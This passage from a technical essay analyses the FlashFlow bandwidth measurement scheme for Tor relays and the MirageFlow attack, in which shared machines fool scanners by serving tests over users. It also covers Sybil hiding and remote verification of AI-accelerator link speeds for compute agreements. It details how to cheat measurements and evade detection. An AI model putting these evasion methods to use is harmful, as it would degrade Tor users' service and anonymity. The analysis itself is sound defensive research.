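Every day the bandwidth authorities agree on a secret random number and use it to schedule their tests. Each authority tests each relay once, at a different random time, and the consensus takes the median of their results. A relay that is fast for only part of the day will probably fail to get credit for its full speed. If seven authorities test a relay that runs at full speed for a quarter of the day, it needs at least four fast results to get a fast median, and the chance of that is about 7%.

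An operator who counts the tests can slow the relay down until the next day once four of the seven authorities have recorded a fast result, because the other three cannot then lower the median. On average the fourth test comes halfway through the day, so the operator would still need the fast connection for about half of the time.

Random timing also protects honest relays. An attacker trying to lower a competing relay's result by flooding it with traffic would have to continue for most of the day. An attacker also cannot delay the measurements by registering thousands of new relays, because FlashFlow reserves time for existing relays and tests new ones in order of arrival.

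The schedule caused some disagreement in *Proposal XXX*, the discussion of the first draft. A reviewer known as teor argued that the coordinators should not communicate with each other, because every link between them could fail or be attacked. The revised proposal lets each authority compute the schedule on its own from information they all have, including a shared random value. At least one of these inputs must stay hidden from the relays, or an operator could calculate the test times too.

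### How much bandwidth the team needs

The team must be able to send considerably more than the relay can carry. Traudt and colleagues tried multiples of 1.5 to 2.5 times a relay's capacity and found that 2.25 was the lowest at which no result fell below 80% of the true figure. They then allowed for results up to 20% too low or 5% too high, which gives

2.25 × 1.05 / 0.80 = 2.95

The FlashFlow paper gives the factor as 2.84 when describing the network scan, but its settings yield 2.95, which it uses in an appendix. The fastest relay in July 2019 had an estimated capacity of 998 Mbit/s, so a team needed nearly 3 Gbit/s to measure it.

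The surplus also shows when the coordinator's estimate is outdated. If a relay's last result was 100 Mbit/s, the team sets aside 295 Mbit/s for the next test, and the coordinator accepts any result below 105 Mbit/s. If the relay has since doubled its capacity to 200 Mbit/s, the result will be well above 105, so the coordinator raises its estimate to at least 200 and repeats the test with about 590 Mbit/s. For a new relay, the coordinator starts from the 75th percentile of relay capacity, which was 51 Mbit/s in June 2019.

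To find out how long a full scan would take, the researchers drew up schedules from Tor's archives for July 2019. A team of three measurers with 1 Gbit/s each could test a typical day's 6,419 relays, which had a total capacity of 608 Gbit/s, in 5 hours (599 slots of 30 seconds). New relays typically needed 30 seconds and never more than 13 minutes.

These times are calculated and assume no gap between tests. Proposal 316 suggests 60-second slots to allow for setup, which would double the 5 hours to 10. Tor has also grown, and its relays have since reported a total of 1,338 Gbit/s. The same team would need about 11 hours to test them with the shorter slots, or 22 with the longer ones. It would also need more than 3 Gbit/s of bandwidth if any relay is much faster than 1 Gbit/s.

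FlashFlow also uses far more data than a test download. To fill 608 Gbit/s of capacity for 30 seconds, every authority would have to send about 2.3 TB and receive as much each day. The web server behind an sbws scanner handles 12 to 15 GB a day. The burden on relays is small, since seven 30-second tests take up 0.24% of a day.

### Accuracy

Traudt and colleagues tested FlashFlow over the internet on a relay in California, with measurers in California, Washington, Bangalore and Amsterdam. They limited the relay to 10, 250, 500 or 750 Mbit/s or left it unlimited, and tried every combination of measurers that had enough bandwidth. They repeated each test seven times over 24 hours. FlashFlow's estimate was within 11% of the relay's true capacity in 95% of runs. All but one of the estimates were between 20% too low and 5% too high.

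When the researchers tested several relays on the same machine at once, 13 of the 14 results stayed within those limits, and the other was 22% too low. This is good accuracy for a 30-second test, but they had chosen the number of connections, the multiple of 2.25 and the test length using the same machines, so relays elsewhere might produce somewhat larger errors. All the relays were honest, so the experiments did not test the limit of 1.33, which comes from the derivation above.

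What matters for users is whether each relay receives the right share of the traffic. The researchers measured this with the network weight error, half the sum of the differences between each relay's share of the weight and its share of the capacity:

network weight error = ½ Σ |*W* − *C*|

Here *W* is a relay's share of the total weight and *C* is its share of the total capacity. The result is the fraction of the total weight that is assigned to the wrong relays. In the four-relay example from the first section, relay D's share rose from 10% to 35.7% and the other three relays' shares fell by the same total, so the error is 25.7%.

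The researchers compared FlashFlow with TorFlow by simulating a network about a twentieth the size of Tor, with 328 relays and the traffic of 40,000 users. The weight error was 4% with FlashFlow and 29% with TorFlow. Even with only honest relays, TorFlow misplaced slightly more weight than D did by cheating. The total error in FlashFlow's capacity estimates was larger than its weight error, at 14%, but an error that affects all relays alike does not change their shares.

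Better weights made the simulated network faster. The median time to download 5 MiB fell by 37%, and the median proportion of downloads that timed out fell from 5% to zero. The network still performed better with FlashFlow and 30% more traffic than with TorFlow and the normal load. The simulation took each relay's highest reported bandwidth as its true capacity, so it did not include the many real relays that can carry more than they have ever reported.

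### How FlashFlow compares with earlier systems

Traudt and colleagues compared the four systems by the advantage an attacker can gain, the server bandwidth needed for measurement, and the time a full measurement takes. The table adds what each inflation factor is based on.

| System | Inflation factor | Basis of the factor | Server bandwidth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | 177 | Simulated attack by one exit | 1 Gbit/s | 2 days |
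| EigenSpeed | 21.5 | Calculated attack by 1,117 relays, with 20% of usable relays trusted | None | 1 day |
| PeerFlow | 10 | Theoretical maximum, with trusted relays providing 20% of capacity | None | 14 days or more |
| FlashFlow | 1.33 | Theoretical maximum for one relay, with *r* at 25% | 3 Gbit/s | 5 hours |

The factors for TorFlow and EigenSpeed come from particular attacks, and a better attack might achieve higher ones. The factors for PeerFlow and FlashFlow are upper limits, but only under each model's assumptions. PeerFlow's factor also depends on how much of the network the trusted relays carry, whereas FlashFlow requires only that most directory authorities rely on honest bandwidth authorities.

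The comparison with TorFlow is the most misleading because the two figures are different ratios. The 177 that Johnson and colleagues found is the ratio of weight to traffic carried, and most of it came from the exit's refusal to serve users. FlashFlow's 1.33 is the ratio of measured capacity to real capacity, regardless of traffic carried.

FlashFlow would look no better than TorFlow if measured in the same way. A relay that answered seven tests a day and served no users would carry traffic for 0.24% of the time. An honest relay with the same capacity that ran at 60% all day would carry about 250 times as much. If the dishonest relay also inflated its result by a factor of 1.33, its weight per unit of traffic would be about 330 times that of the honest one. This calculation is only rough, but it shows that FlashFlow's advantage over TorFlow is its firm limit on false claims, and that it does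 almost nothing to stop relays from serving tests but not users.

### Burst speed and sustained speed

A relay may reach a speed for 30 seconds that it could not sustain all day. Some hosting companies allow short bursts above the normal rate, and on a shared network a machine can run faster while its neighbours are idle. Traudt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect testing at random times to correct for idle neighbours, because the median of several tests should reflect typical conditions.

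FlashFlow protects against deliberate bursts by taking the median of 30 one-second readings. If a provider allows 1 Gbit/s for 10 seconds and then cuts the rate to 100 Mbit/s, 20 of the 30 readings are slow and the result is 100 Mbit/s. If the burst lasts 20 seconds, the result is 1 Gbit/s. The test detects only limits that take effect within about 15 seconds.

Many limits take much longer to take effect, above all a monthly data allowance. Seven tests a day at 1 Gbit/s use about 0.8 TB a month in each direction, while filling the same link continuously would use 324 TB. An operator could therefore rent a server with a fast connection and a small allowance, pass every test, and have little data left for users. Traudt and colleagues reply that TorFlow has the same weakness, since none of its downloads is larger than 64 MiB. That is a fair argument for replacing TorFlow, but FlashFlow's tests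 still don't show that a relay can sustain its measured speed. Longer tests would help, but a five-minute test would use ten times as much data and slow busy relays for ten times as long.

### Passing the test without serving users

FlashFlow does not try to hide its tests. *TorMult* (2023) argues that this makes selective service even easier than under sbws, because a relay must handle test circuits differently and can easily tell them apart from others. It also points out that a relay could pass the test traffic on to a more powerful server. Traudt and colleagues concede that several relays on one machine could each be credited with the whole machine's capacity.

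Traudt and colleagues also accept that a relay can pass FlashFlow's tests while carrying little or no user traffic. They consider this easy to notice and leave detecting it to later work. In proposal 316, they suggest sending an ordinary stream of data through the relay before, during and after a test and checking whether the stream slows.

This suggestion is more promising than the attempts to disguise whole bandwidth tests. A relay can recognize a capacity test by the large amount of data it needs, but a check on whether the relay serves users at all could be a single page download from an unknown address. The check would reveal a relay that drops all its users, but it would be less effective against one that slows them by a third, because the speeds of honest relays also vary that much from hour to hour.

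Mathewson worried instead that the tests could help someone trace users. A test visibly slows a busy relay's users for 30 seconds, so an attacker who noticed a matching pause in a user's download might infer that the relay was on that user's circuit. The relay's second-by-second reports would also give the coordinator more detail about user traffic than Tor had previously been willing to publish.

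Traudt answered that each bandwidth authority would probably run its own measurers, and that most of the danger disappears on relays that are not busy enough to slow anyone down. An attacker could also exploit natural variation in a relay's speed. He suggested testing known relays weekly instead of daily, or having groups of relays restrict user traffic at the same time, so that an attacker could trace a pause only to a group. At the October meeting, the developers considered having the relay report a single total at the end of the test, which would reveal less but might be less accurate.

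### Why Tor has not adopted it

Under Proposal 316, Tor would introduce FlashFlow gradually. At first, FlashFlow would measure only relays whose operators had volunteered. Next, a coordinator and one measurer on a single 1 Gbit/s machine would collect data for study. Given the factor of 2.95, that machine could accurately measure relays of up to about 340 Mbit/s. Finally, Tor would either replace sbws with FlashFlow or keep sbws and give it FlashFlow's capacity estimates in place of the relays' own reports.

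The developers added the revised proposal to Tor's collection in September 2020 but raised practical objections at the meeting a month later. They were still introducing sbws, one directory authority at a time, and feared that with two new systems running they would not know which had caused a fault. They had no automatic way to check that the network still worked properly after a change. They also had to decide how to weight relays during the transition, when only some relays would have the necessary software.

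Perry co-wrote the proposal but wanted more experiments on the live network first. Performance graphs associated with the 2019 speed test had worried the developers, and he was not convinced that FlashFlow would improve the slowest downloads. The simulation left out relays that share a machine, relays limited by their processors, and lasting imbalances between parts of the network. Perry wanted to try combinations of FlashFlow, sbws and the earlier speed test for about a week at a time, before the whole network upgraded.

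The first of these obstacles is largely gone, since most bandwidth authorities were running sbws by early 2022. But the Tor Project has neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. Its *Tor proposals by status* still listed it as a draft in January 2026, meaning that it was incomplete and open for discussion, and a copy of the proposal from February had the same status. The objections on record concern the risks of introducing FlashFlow and its effects on users' speed and privacy, not the limit of 1.33.

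If Tor combines the two systems, whether that limit holds will depend on how it combines them. Under the present formula, a relay that favoured sbws's test downloads could still multiply its FlashFlow result several times. Traudt and colleagues propose treating FlashFlow's figure as a maximum that less secure measurements, including a relay's reports about its own load, could only lower. A relay that falsely reported being busy would then lose traffic.

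## One machine behind many relays

FlashFlow's limit of 1.33 applies to each relay separately, but one machine can run many relays. Suppose *n* relays share a machine that can forward traffic at rate *C*. If a verifier tests them one at a time while the others are idle, each relay reaches the full *C*, and the results total *nC*. If the verifier tests them all at once, the results total *C*. Each result can be accurate, because the error comes from adding them. Under FlashFlow, an operator who also overstated user traffic could get credit for up to 1.33*n* times the machine's capacity.

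### When sharing inflates the total

Sharing a machine does no harm if something else limits each relay first. A Tor relay does most of its work on one processor core, and the fastest relay in the FlashFlow laboratory forwarded 1.25 Gbit/s. Let *c* be the most that one core can forward and *C* the capacity of the link that the relays share. The inflation factor for the whole group is the sum of the separate results divided by the joint result:

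*n* × min(*c*, *C*) / min(*nc*, *C*)

With *c* at 1.25 Gbit/s and a core for each relay, the factor varies widely:

| Relays | Shared link | Sum of separate tests | Result of a joint test | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 4 |
| 4 | 10 Gbit/s | 5 Gbit/s | 5 Gbit/s | 1 |
| 16 | 10 Gbit/s | 20 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 2 |
| 128 | 10 Gbit/s | 160 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 16 |

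In *Measuring the Accuracy of Tor Relays' Advertised Bandwidths*, a relay operator, NOC (2019), described a machine with a 10 Gbit/s link and four relays, each of which can run at full speed without slowing the others. Dividing the machine's capacity among the relays would make all four look too slow.

NOC was responding to Jansen's warning about his own 2019 speed test. The test loaded one relay at a time, so relays behind the same network card would each report the card's full capacity. Shared links therefore inflated the resulting total of 550 Gbit/s, which weakens the claim that it was a lower bound for Tor's capacity.

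Tor's current scanner, sbws, partly corrects for the effect of relays honestly sharing a machine. A test through one relay competes with the users of every relay on the machine, so it slows down when the machine is overloaded. A relay on a busy machine also rarely gets the full link for 10 seconds, which lowers its observed bandwidth. A dishonest operator has to get around both effects.

### MirageFlow

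Sendner and colleagues inflated the measured bandwidth of several relays by running them on one machine that favored tests over users. They presented the attack as MirageFlow in 2024, and *TorMult* is a 2023 preprint of the same work. When a test reaches one of the relays, the machine drops user traffic on all of them and gives the test its full bandwidth. It does the same when a test reaches the next relay.

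The researchers asked Tor's safety board for permission to try this on the live network. The board refused because the attack might disrupt users' traffic, so the researchers built a private network where five relays shared a machine limited to 50 MB/s. The scanner measured the relays at 31 to 35 MB/s each, or 168 MB/s in total, which is 3.4 times the machine's limit. Adding relays did not lower each relay's result. The scanner measured the first relay at 25 MB/s alone and 31 MB/s alongside four others, and the researchers attributed the rise to some unlucky early measurements.

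A second version of the attack can keep serving users. The attacker's router sends test traffic to one fast server, while slow, cheap servers carry the users' traffic. In the experiment, three slow servers ran six relays each and the fast server had a limit of 50 MB/s. The relays measured about 11 MB/s each and 204 MB/s in total. (The paper's text mentions 16 relays, but its chart shows 18 results, and these add up to 204.)

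The inflation factor depends on the baseline. The paper claims a factor of nearly half the number of relays, apparently by comparing the total with a baseline of 25 MB/s. In their conference talk, Sendner and colleagues gave 272%, which matches a baseline of 75 MB/s, the combined limit of the three slow servers. All four servers had a combined limit of 125 MB/s, so the relays received only 1.6 times the bandwidth that the attacker's hardware could have provided honestly. The experiment shows that the rerouting works, but it was too small to show a large gain.

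### How often tests coincide

MirageFlow is less effective when scanners test two relays on the machine at the same time, because the tests then share the machine's bandwidth. Sendner and colleagues estimated how often this happens using the 10,440 bandwidth files that Tor's bandwidth authorities published from May to July 2022.

The files record when each test ended but not when it began. A test takes at least 25 seconds, yet results from one authority often came closer together than that, so each authority must have run several tests in parallel, usually four. The researchers randomly assigned the results to parallel sequences, repeated this 120 times, and estimated a typical duration of 39 seconds. They then drew smaller groups from a declared family of 120 relays and counted how many of each group's tests overlapped. A relay received full credit for the machine's capacity if it was tested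 alone, and half if it was tested at the same time as one other.

| Relays on the machine | Estimated inflation factor | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.91 | 99% |
| 20 | 19.16 | 96% |
| 30 | 28.03 | 93% |
| 120 | 92.52 | 77% |

In the group of 120 relays, 59% of tests did not overlap with any other test in the group. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Five authorities each run four tests at a time, so 20 tests are under way at any moment. A 39-second test overlaps with about 40 others, including those already running when it starts and those that start before it ends. If the scanners choose at random from 7,000 relays, each of those 40 tests has a 1.7% chance of involving another relay in the group, so the chance that none does is about 50%.

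In its breakdown of the remaining tests, the paper puts pairs at 28% and groups of three at 0.15%, which leaves about 13% of tests unexplained. The factor of 92.52 comes out roughly right only if that 13% consists of tests on three or more relays at once.

The real cost of coinciding tests is probably smaller than the estimate. The researchers counted an overlap of less than a second as if it halved the result. The weight formula also uses the larger of two ratios, one of which ignores a relay's slower downloads, so an occasional slow test does little damage. And with Tor's limit of about 11 MB/s per stream, a machine with 100 MB/s could serve nine tests at once without slowing any of them. (Relays in the private network tested faster than 11 MB/s, so the limit evidently did not apply there.)

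### Ten servers against the network

The paper's most striking claim is that ten servers with 100 MB/s each could gain control of half of Tor's traffic. Tor's advertised bandwidth averaged 678 Gbit/s in 2022, so an attacker would need credit for another 678 Gbit/s. The researchers put 109 relays on each server, for which their fitted curve gives an inflation factor of about 85.7:

10 × 100 MB/s × 85.7 = 85,700 MB/s ≈ 686 Gbit/s

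The arithmetic is correct, but the result is how often clients would choose the attacker's relays, not how much traffic those relays would carry. Ten such servers can together forward 8 Gbit/s. In their talk, Sendner and colleagues put Tor's user traffic at 300 Gbit/s. Half of that is 150 Gbit/s, nearly 20 times the servers' capacity, so most users who chose these relays would get very slow connections or none. The attacker could still try to link the two ends of a circuit during its setup, as Bauer's relays did.

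The calculation also assumes that Tor credits every relay with 100 MB/s. Under the stream limit, most of that credit would have to come from the relays' own reports. Each relay could honestly report 100 MB/s if the operator gave it the whole machine for 10 seconds every few days.

Tor has also grown since 2022. An attacker would need 20 servers and about 2,180 relays to match the 1,338 Gbit/s that Tor's relays reported in December 2026. In a network of about 10,000 relays, that many new ones would probably be noticed unless the attacker added them slowly and disguised them well.

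### The limit on relays per address

In 2007, Bauer and McCoy proposed the first defence, a limit on the number of relays per network address. The Tor Project's *109 no sharing ips* records an alternative that Dingledine suggested, which was to accept up to five relays per address but cap their combined declared bandwidth at 5 MB/s. This would have addressed shared capacity directly, but like any fixed cap it would have held back fast honest machines, and an attacker could have avoided it by obtaining more addresses.

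Tor limited the number of relays instead, and for years allowed two per address. Honest operators found this increasingly expensive. Tor cannot spread one relay's work over many cores, so an operator needs dozens of relays to fully use a processor with 128 threads. By January 2023 such processors were common, and the price of an address had risen from about €6 in 2013 to between €50 and €55. That month three groups that run many relays, including Artikel 10, whose relay family Sendner and colleagues had used to model their attack, asked for a limit of 32, or for exceptions on request, in the Tor Project's *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8*. They argued that the existing limit probably stopped only poorly organised attackers.

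Tor raised the limit on relays per IP address to four in February 2023 (Tor Project, *4 relays per IP address are allowed from now (Feb 2023) on*, 2023) and to eight in June. Georg (2023), in *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*, called the increase a stopgap until relays could run on Arti, Tor's new software, which was still some years away. The limit appears to have stayed at eight since.

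The effect on an attacker can be put in money. Ten servers with 109 relays each would need the following numbers of addresses:

| Relays allowed per address | Addresses needed | Cost at €50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 550 | €27,500 |
| 8 | 140 | €7,000 |
| 32 | 40 | €2,000 |

At the 2013 price, the same attacker would have paid €3,300 under the old limit of two. The attack therefore cost more in 2023 under the limit of eight than it had ten years earlier under the limit of two. This supports the argument in *Increasing Tor relays per IP address*, by Nothing to hide, another of the three groups, that the price of addresses had already made such attacks much more expensive. A government could still afford any of these sums.

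The number of relays on a machine is also poor evidence of dishonesty. In *New constraint* (2025), a Tor Project mailing-list discussion, the operator 1AEO planned to run up to two relays per processor core. On a 64-core server, that would be 128 relays, more than the largest group in the MirageFlow estimate.

### Declared families and hidden groups

Declaring relays as a family does not reduce their weight, so MirageFlow works just as well with declared relays. Sendner and colleagues declared theirs in the private network so that no circuit would pass through the machine twice.

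But an attacker who declares a family cannot hold both ends of a circuit. If the ten servers held half the weight in both the guard and the exit positions, their undeclared relays would fill both ends of about 25% of circuits. Tor's rule against choosing two relays from the same address range would lower this to about 22.5% if each server used a different range. Attackers who want to link users to destinations therefore have a strong reason to hide that their relays belong together.

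Sybil detection is the search for relays that one party runs without declaring them. Sybilhunter, a program by Winter and colleagues, looks for relays with similar names, contact details, addresses and uptimes. To test it, Sendner and colleagues inserted five invented relays into Tor's archived records for May 2023, each with a different name, contact, address, software version and bandwidth. Sybilhunter did not find them, so a careful attacker can hide five relays. Hiding a thousand would be harder, because the attacker would need many address ranges and believable differences in when the relays started and stopped.

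Tor's developers have also discussed how to find shared machines when nobody is trying to hide them. Jansen suggested looking for relays with the same or nearby addresses. The developer teor added other clues, such as clocks that are wrong by the same amount, and pointed out that even a machine identifier would not link separate machines behind one router. The second version of MirageFlow uses that arrangement. Addresses are unreliable clues even for honest relays. Marco (2019), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Tor Relays' Advertised Bandwidths*, wrote that each relay on his servers had its own address and that only the newer IPv6 addresses were similar.

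### Testing suspects together

Testing relays at the same time is a direct way to detect shared capacity. Traudt and colleagues proposed using FlashFlow to do this for pairs of relays that belong to one family or look like Sybils. If two relays each reach 800 Mbit/s when tested alone but only 800 Mbit/s in total when tested together, they share a machine or link, and each should get credit for 400 Mbit/s. If several pairs have relays in common, the verifier would treat all the connected relays as one group and divide the capacity among them.

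FlashFlow could not test every pair of relays. The 10,322 relays counted in December 2026 form about 53 million pairs, and testing them one after another at 30 seconds each would take 50 years. The method therefore needs a list of suspects, and it would miss an attacker who stays off that list.

Pairwise tests also reduce the inflation without removing it. An attacker with *n* relays who buys enough capacity for two simultaneous tests passes every pairwise test and gets credit for *n*/2 times that capacity. If the verifier tests *k* relays at once, the factor falls to *n*/*k*, reaching 1 only when the verifier tests all *n* together. The same would apply if a verifier tested accelerators a few at a time.

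Testing the whole group at once need not take much bandwidth. A FlashFlow team with 3 Gbit/s could send 25 Mbit/s to each of 120 suspected relays simultaneously. Independent relays with enough capacity would return all the traffic, but relays sharing one 800 Mbit/s link could return little more than a quarter of it.

Sendner and colleagues object that FlashFlow lets a relay refuse a test, so a group of relays could make sure that no two of them are ever tested at the same time. Proposal 316 supports this objection. In it, Traudt and colleagues allow a relay to answer that it is unwilling to be measured at that moment, and in the first stage of their plan the coordinator keeps using a relay's latest result for a week. A relay could therefore refuse several tests in a row and keep its old estimate. A relay also accepts at most two tests a day from each team, so a team would need 60 days to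 test one suspect alongside each of 119 other relays, one pair at a time.

These rules could be changed so that the coordinator tests suspected relays together. It can already place several relays in the same time slot if it has enough bandwidth. It could also withdraw a relay's credit after a refusal. If relays accepted separate tests but kept refusing joint ones, that would be evidence that they share a machine, although an honest relay may sometimes be offline or have to decline.

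Sendner and colleagues prefer to start with the existing scanners. If the bandwidth authorities recorded when each test began as well as when it ended, they could look for relays whose results drop whenever their tests overlap, then test those relays together to confirm that they share a machine. Each authority could do this alone, since it already runs about four tests in parallel, but four streams of 11 MB/s total only 44 MB/s, which a machine with 100 MB/s could carry without slowing down if it dropped its users' traffic. Exposing such a machine would take about ten simultaneous tests, so several authorities would have to work together.

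Joint tests would also help people who use honest operators' relays. In an exchange archived by the Tor Project (2020), Perry predicted that FlashFlow would overload relays on shared machines if it credited each relay with the full capacity of the link. He suspected that such overloading had contributed to the slow connections seen after the 2019 speed test. He wanted relays to be able to declare that they share a machine, but noted that a rogue relay might then falsely claim to share someone else's machine and distort its results.

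In reply, teor suggested assuming that relays with nearby addresses share a link and letting operators correct the assumption. This would require a compromise between "false sharing", which would give independent relays too little traffic, and "missed sharing", which would give relays on one machine too much.

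## Proving the bandwidth between accelerators from a distance

FlashFlow's measurers can fill a relay's link from outside because it leads to the internet, but the fastest links in an AI cluster connect accelerators only to each other. To measure the speed of those links, a distant verifier has to make the prover's own devices exchange data and estimate the speed from the time they take. So far, the case for such a test rests on arithmetic and research on related problems, not experiments.

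### Four layers of bandwidth

An accelerator reads and writes its own memory, exchanges data with the other accelerators in its rack over dedicated links, and reaches other racks through a network card. The site's outside line connects the whole cluster to the internet. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* compares two generations of NVIDIA racks, each with 72 GPUs joined by links called NVLink:

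| Layer | Blackwell Ultra, per GPU | Vera Rubin, per GPU | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 8 TB/s | about 22 TB/s | Reads and writes together |
| NVLink, within the rack | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Both directions |
| Network card, between racks | 800 Gbit/s (0.1 TB/s) | 1.6 Tbit/s (0.2 TB/s) | One direction |

The bandwidth of a cluster's connection to the outside varies by site. For example, a whole cluster might share a line of 100 Gbit/s, or 0.0125 TB/s.

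Two honest people can disagree widely about these figures. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* labels the older NVLink's 1.8 TB/s as bidirectional, so a GPU can send only 0.9 TB/s. If NVIDIA counts the newer links the same way, a Rubin GPU can send 1.8 TB/s in each direction. A network card's stated speed, by convention, already applies to each direction. StorageReview's table lists the newer card at 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times too fast because it uses bytes where NVIDIA's figure, 1.6 Tbit/s, is in bits.

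Adding up the bandwidth of every GPU overstates what a rack can deliver by another factor of two. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the rack, which is 3.6 TB/s for each of 72 GPUs. But every byte that leaves one GPU enters another, so the sum counts it twice, and the rack can deliver about 130 TB/s. A claim about a cluster's bandwidth is hard to interpret unless the prover states the layer, the unit and the direction.

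### "At least" and "at most"

A company that rents out a cluster claims that its links can carry at least some bandwidth *B*, while a government that has agreed to keep its clusters slow claims that their links carry at most *B*.

A fast result in a speed test can prove a claim that a link has at least a given bandwidth, or refute a claim that it has at most a given bandwidth. No speed test can prove an "at most" claim, because the prover may have deliberately run the link below its capacity.

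Many tests cannot prove an "at least" claim either. *On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques* (Karame, Gubler and Čapkun, 2009) describes attacks on two common methods of estimating a distant computer's bandwidth. In the packet-pair method, the verifier sends two large packets back to back. If the prover's link has bandwidth *B*, a packet of size *S* takes *S*/*B* to cross it, so the second packet arrives that much later than the first. The prover answers each packet, and the verifier works out *B* from the gap between the answers. For 1,500-byte packets on a 100 Mbit/s link, the gap is 120 microseconds.

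A prover who wants to appear slower delays the second answer by

*S* × (1/*B*<sub>claimed</sub> − 1/*B*<sub>real</sub>)

This prover would wait an extra 1,080 microseconds to pass for a 10 Mbit/s link. It can appear faster by waiting until both packets have arrived and then sending the two answers as close together as it likes. The answers are small, so the link does not spread them out again.

The other method compares the round-trip times of packets of different sizes. A prover with a 10 Mbit/s connection passed for one with 100 Mbit/s by delaying its answers to small packets. Karame and colleagues concluded that a complete defence might be impossible without trusted components in the network itself.

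Both methods let a prover exaggerate its bandwidth because they infer speed from small differences in timing, which the prover controls. FlashFlow and Proof of Backhaul instead require the prover to receive a large amount of data within a limited time. Delaying responses can then only lower the measured bandwidth, so these tests can support a claim of minimum bandwidth even if the prover is dishonest.

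### Proposals that need an "at most" claim

Most recent proposals to regulate interconnects require proof that bandwidth is below a limit, which a speed test cannot provide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that a large training run might take 100 times as long. During training, the groups may have to exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's weights, which take up about as much space as the model. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, that is 2 TB, which takes 10 seconds to send at 200 GB/s and 1,000 seconds at 2 GB/s. A finished model answering questions receives and sends only text, at a few bytes per word, so the limit would slow training far more than use.

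*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes limiting bandwidth between groups of chips either physically, with slow cables and separation, or logically, with restrictions built into the chips or their firmware. It calls for verifying both kinds of limit. It also points to newer training methods that achieve similar results with less bandwidth, which would weaken the case for limiting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

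An operator could leave a firmware cap in place while the inspector watched and remove it later. To verify any of these limits, the inspector would have to examine the cables and chips, or rely on something in the hardware that the operator cannot change.

### The link limit in the US export rules

The United States once used link speed as a legal threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export certain chips to China. The main paragraph covered chips that met two conditions. Their total transfer rate to and from other chips, except volatile memory, had to be at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Their processing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. This paragraph did not cover a chip with 590 GB/s of links, however fast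 it computed. The NVLink connections of a Blackwell Ultra GPU alone have three times the threshold rate.

The rule used the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so exporters did not have to measure anything. This is a self-report, but it is safer than a relay's. A brochure describes every unit of a model, so customers would complain if the links were slower than promised. If a manufacturer understated the speed to stay below the threshold, a regulator could buy one chip, run it at full speed and refute the claim.

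The rule also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a manufacturer could not escape the limit by restricting a chip's speed in a way that software could undo. A speed test of such a chip would have shown only the restricted speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the paragraph containing the transfer-rate condition with simpler ones, effective 17 November 2023. One aim was to simplify the calculations. Another, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new test combined processing performance with a density measure, which an official said would stop buyers from combining smaller chips to reach similar performance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways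 to verify AI agreements, likewise describes thresholds based on total computation or processing speed.

The 2022 limit applied to a chip's design, but a verifier of clusters needs to know how the chips were connected after delivery.

### Why outside traffic cannot fill the links

A Blackwell Ultra GPU can send 0.9 TB/s, or 7.2 Tbit/s, over NVLink. A FlashFlow team needs nearly three times its target's capacity, so testing the links of one GPU would take about 20 Tbit/s. That is about 15 times the 1,338 Gbit/s that all of Tor's relays together reported in December 2026.

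Even a team with that much bandwidth could not deliver it, because all its traffic would have to enter through the site's outside line, and 100 Gbit/s would fill only 1.4% of the GPU's NVLink capacity. The test data therefore has to originate inside the cluster, on devices that the prover controls. The verifier then loses an advantage that FlashFlow's measurers have, since they know that a relay has received their random cells because they made the cells themselves.

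### A short challenge and a long exchange

The verifier can send a short random number, the seed, and have the devices expand it into a large amount of data. They exchange *V* bytes of this data and return a short answer that depends on all of it. If the data really crosses a link with bandwidth *B* in one direction, the time *T* between challenge and answer must satisfy

*T* ≥ *V*/*B*, and therefore *B* ≥ *V*/*T*

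With 90 GB of data, different links would give very different times:

| Link | Bandwidth in one direction | Time for 90 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Vera Rubin | 1.8 TB/s | 0.05 s |
| NVLink, Blackwell Ultra | 0.9 TB/s | 0.1 s |
| Network card, 1.6 Tbit/s | 200 GB/s | 0.45 s |
| Network card, 800 Gbit/s | 100 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| Network card, 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB/s | 1.8 s |
| Outside line, 100 Gbit/s | 12.5 GB/s | 7.2 s |

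These times assume the manufacturers' ratings. Real exchanges also take time to start and coordinate the devices, so a verifier would first have to time an honest cluster of the same model. An answer after 0.15 seconds would prove at least 600 GB/s, but only if the devices could not have produced it without the exchange.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) successfully used timing for a related purpose, checking that a GPU was running the right program. The GPU receives a random challenge and computes a checksum over the program's own code, using all its processing units. An attacker who has altered the program must add instructions to hide the change, and these take time. On an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to the repeated part of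 the program raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above the alarm threshold of 0.4964.

SAGE tests computation rather than links. It shows that GPUs can run regularly enough to be timed precisely, but Ivanov and colleagues had to assume that the verifier knew the GPU's exact model, memory design and clock speed. A verifier testing links would need to know the same things, because a faster chip has more ways to avoid exchanging data.

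### Avoiding the exchange

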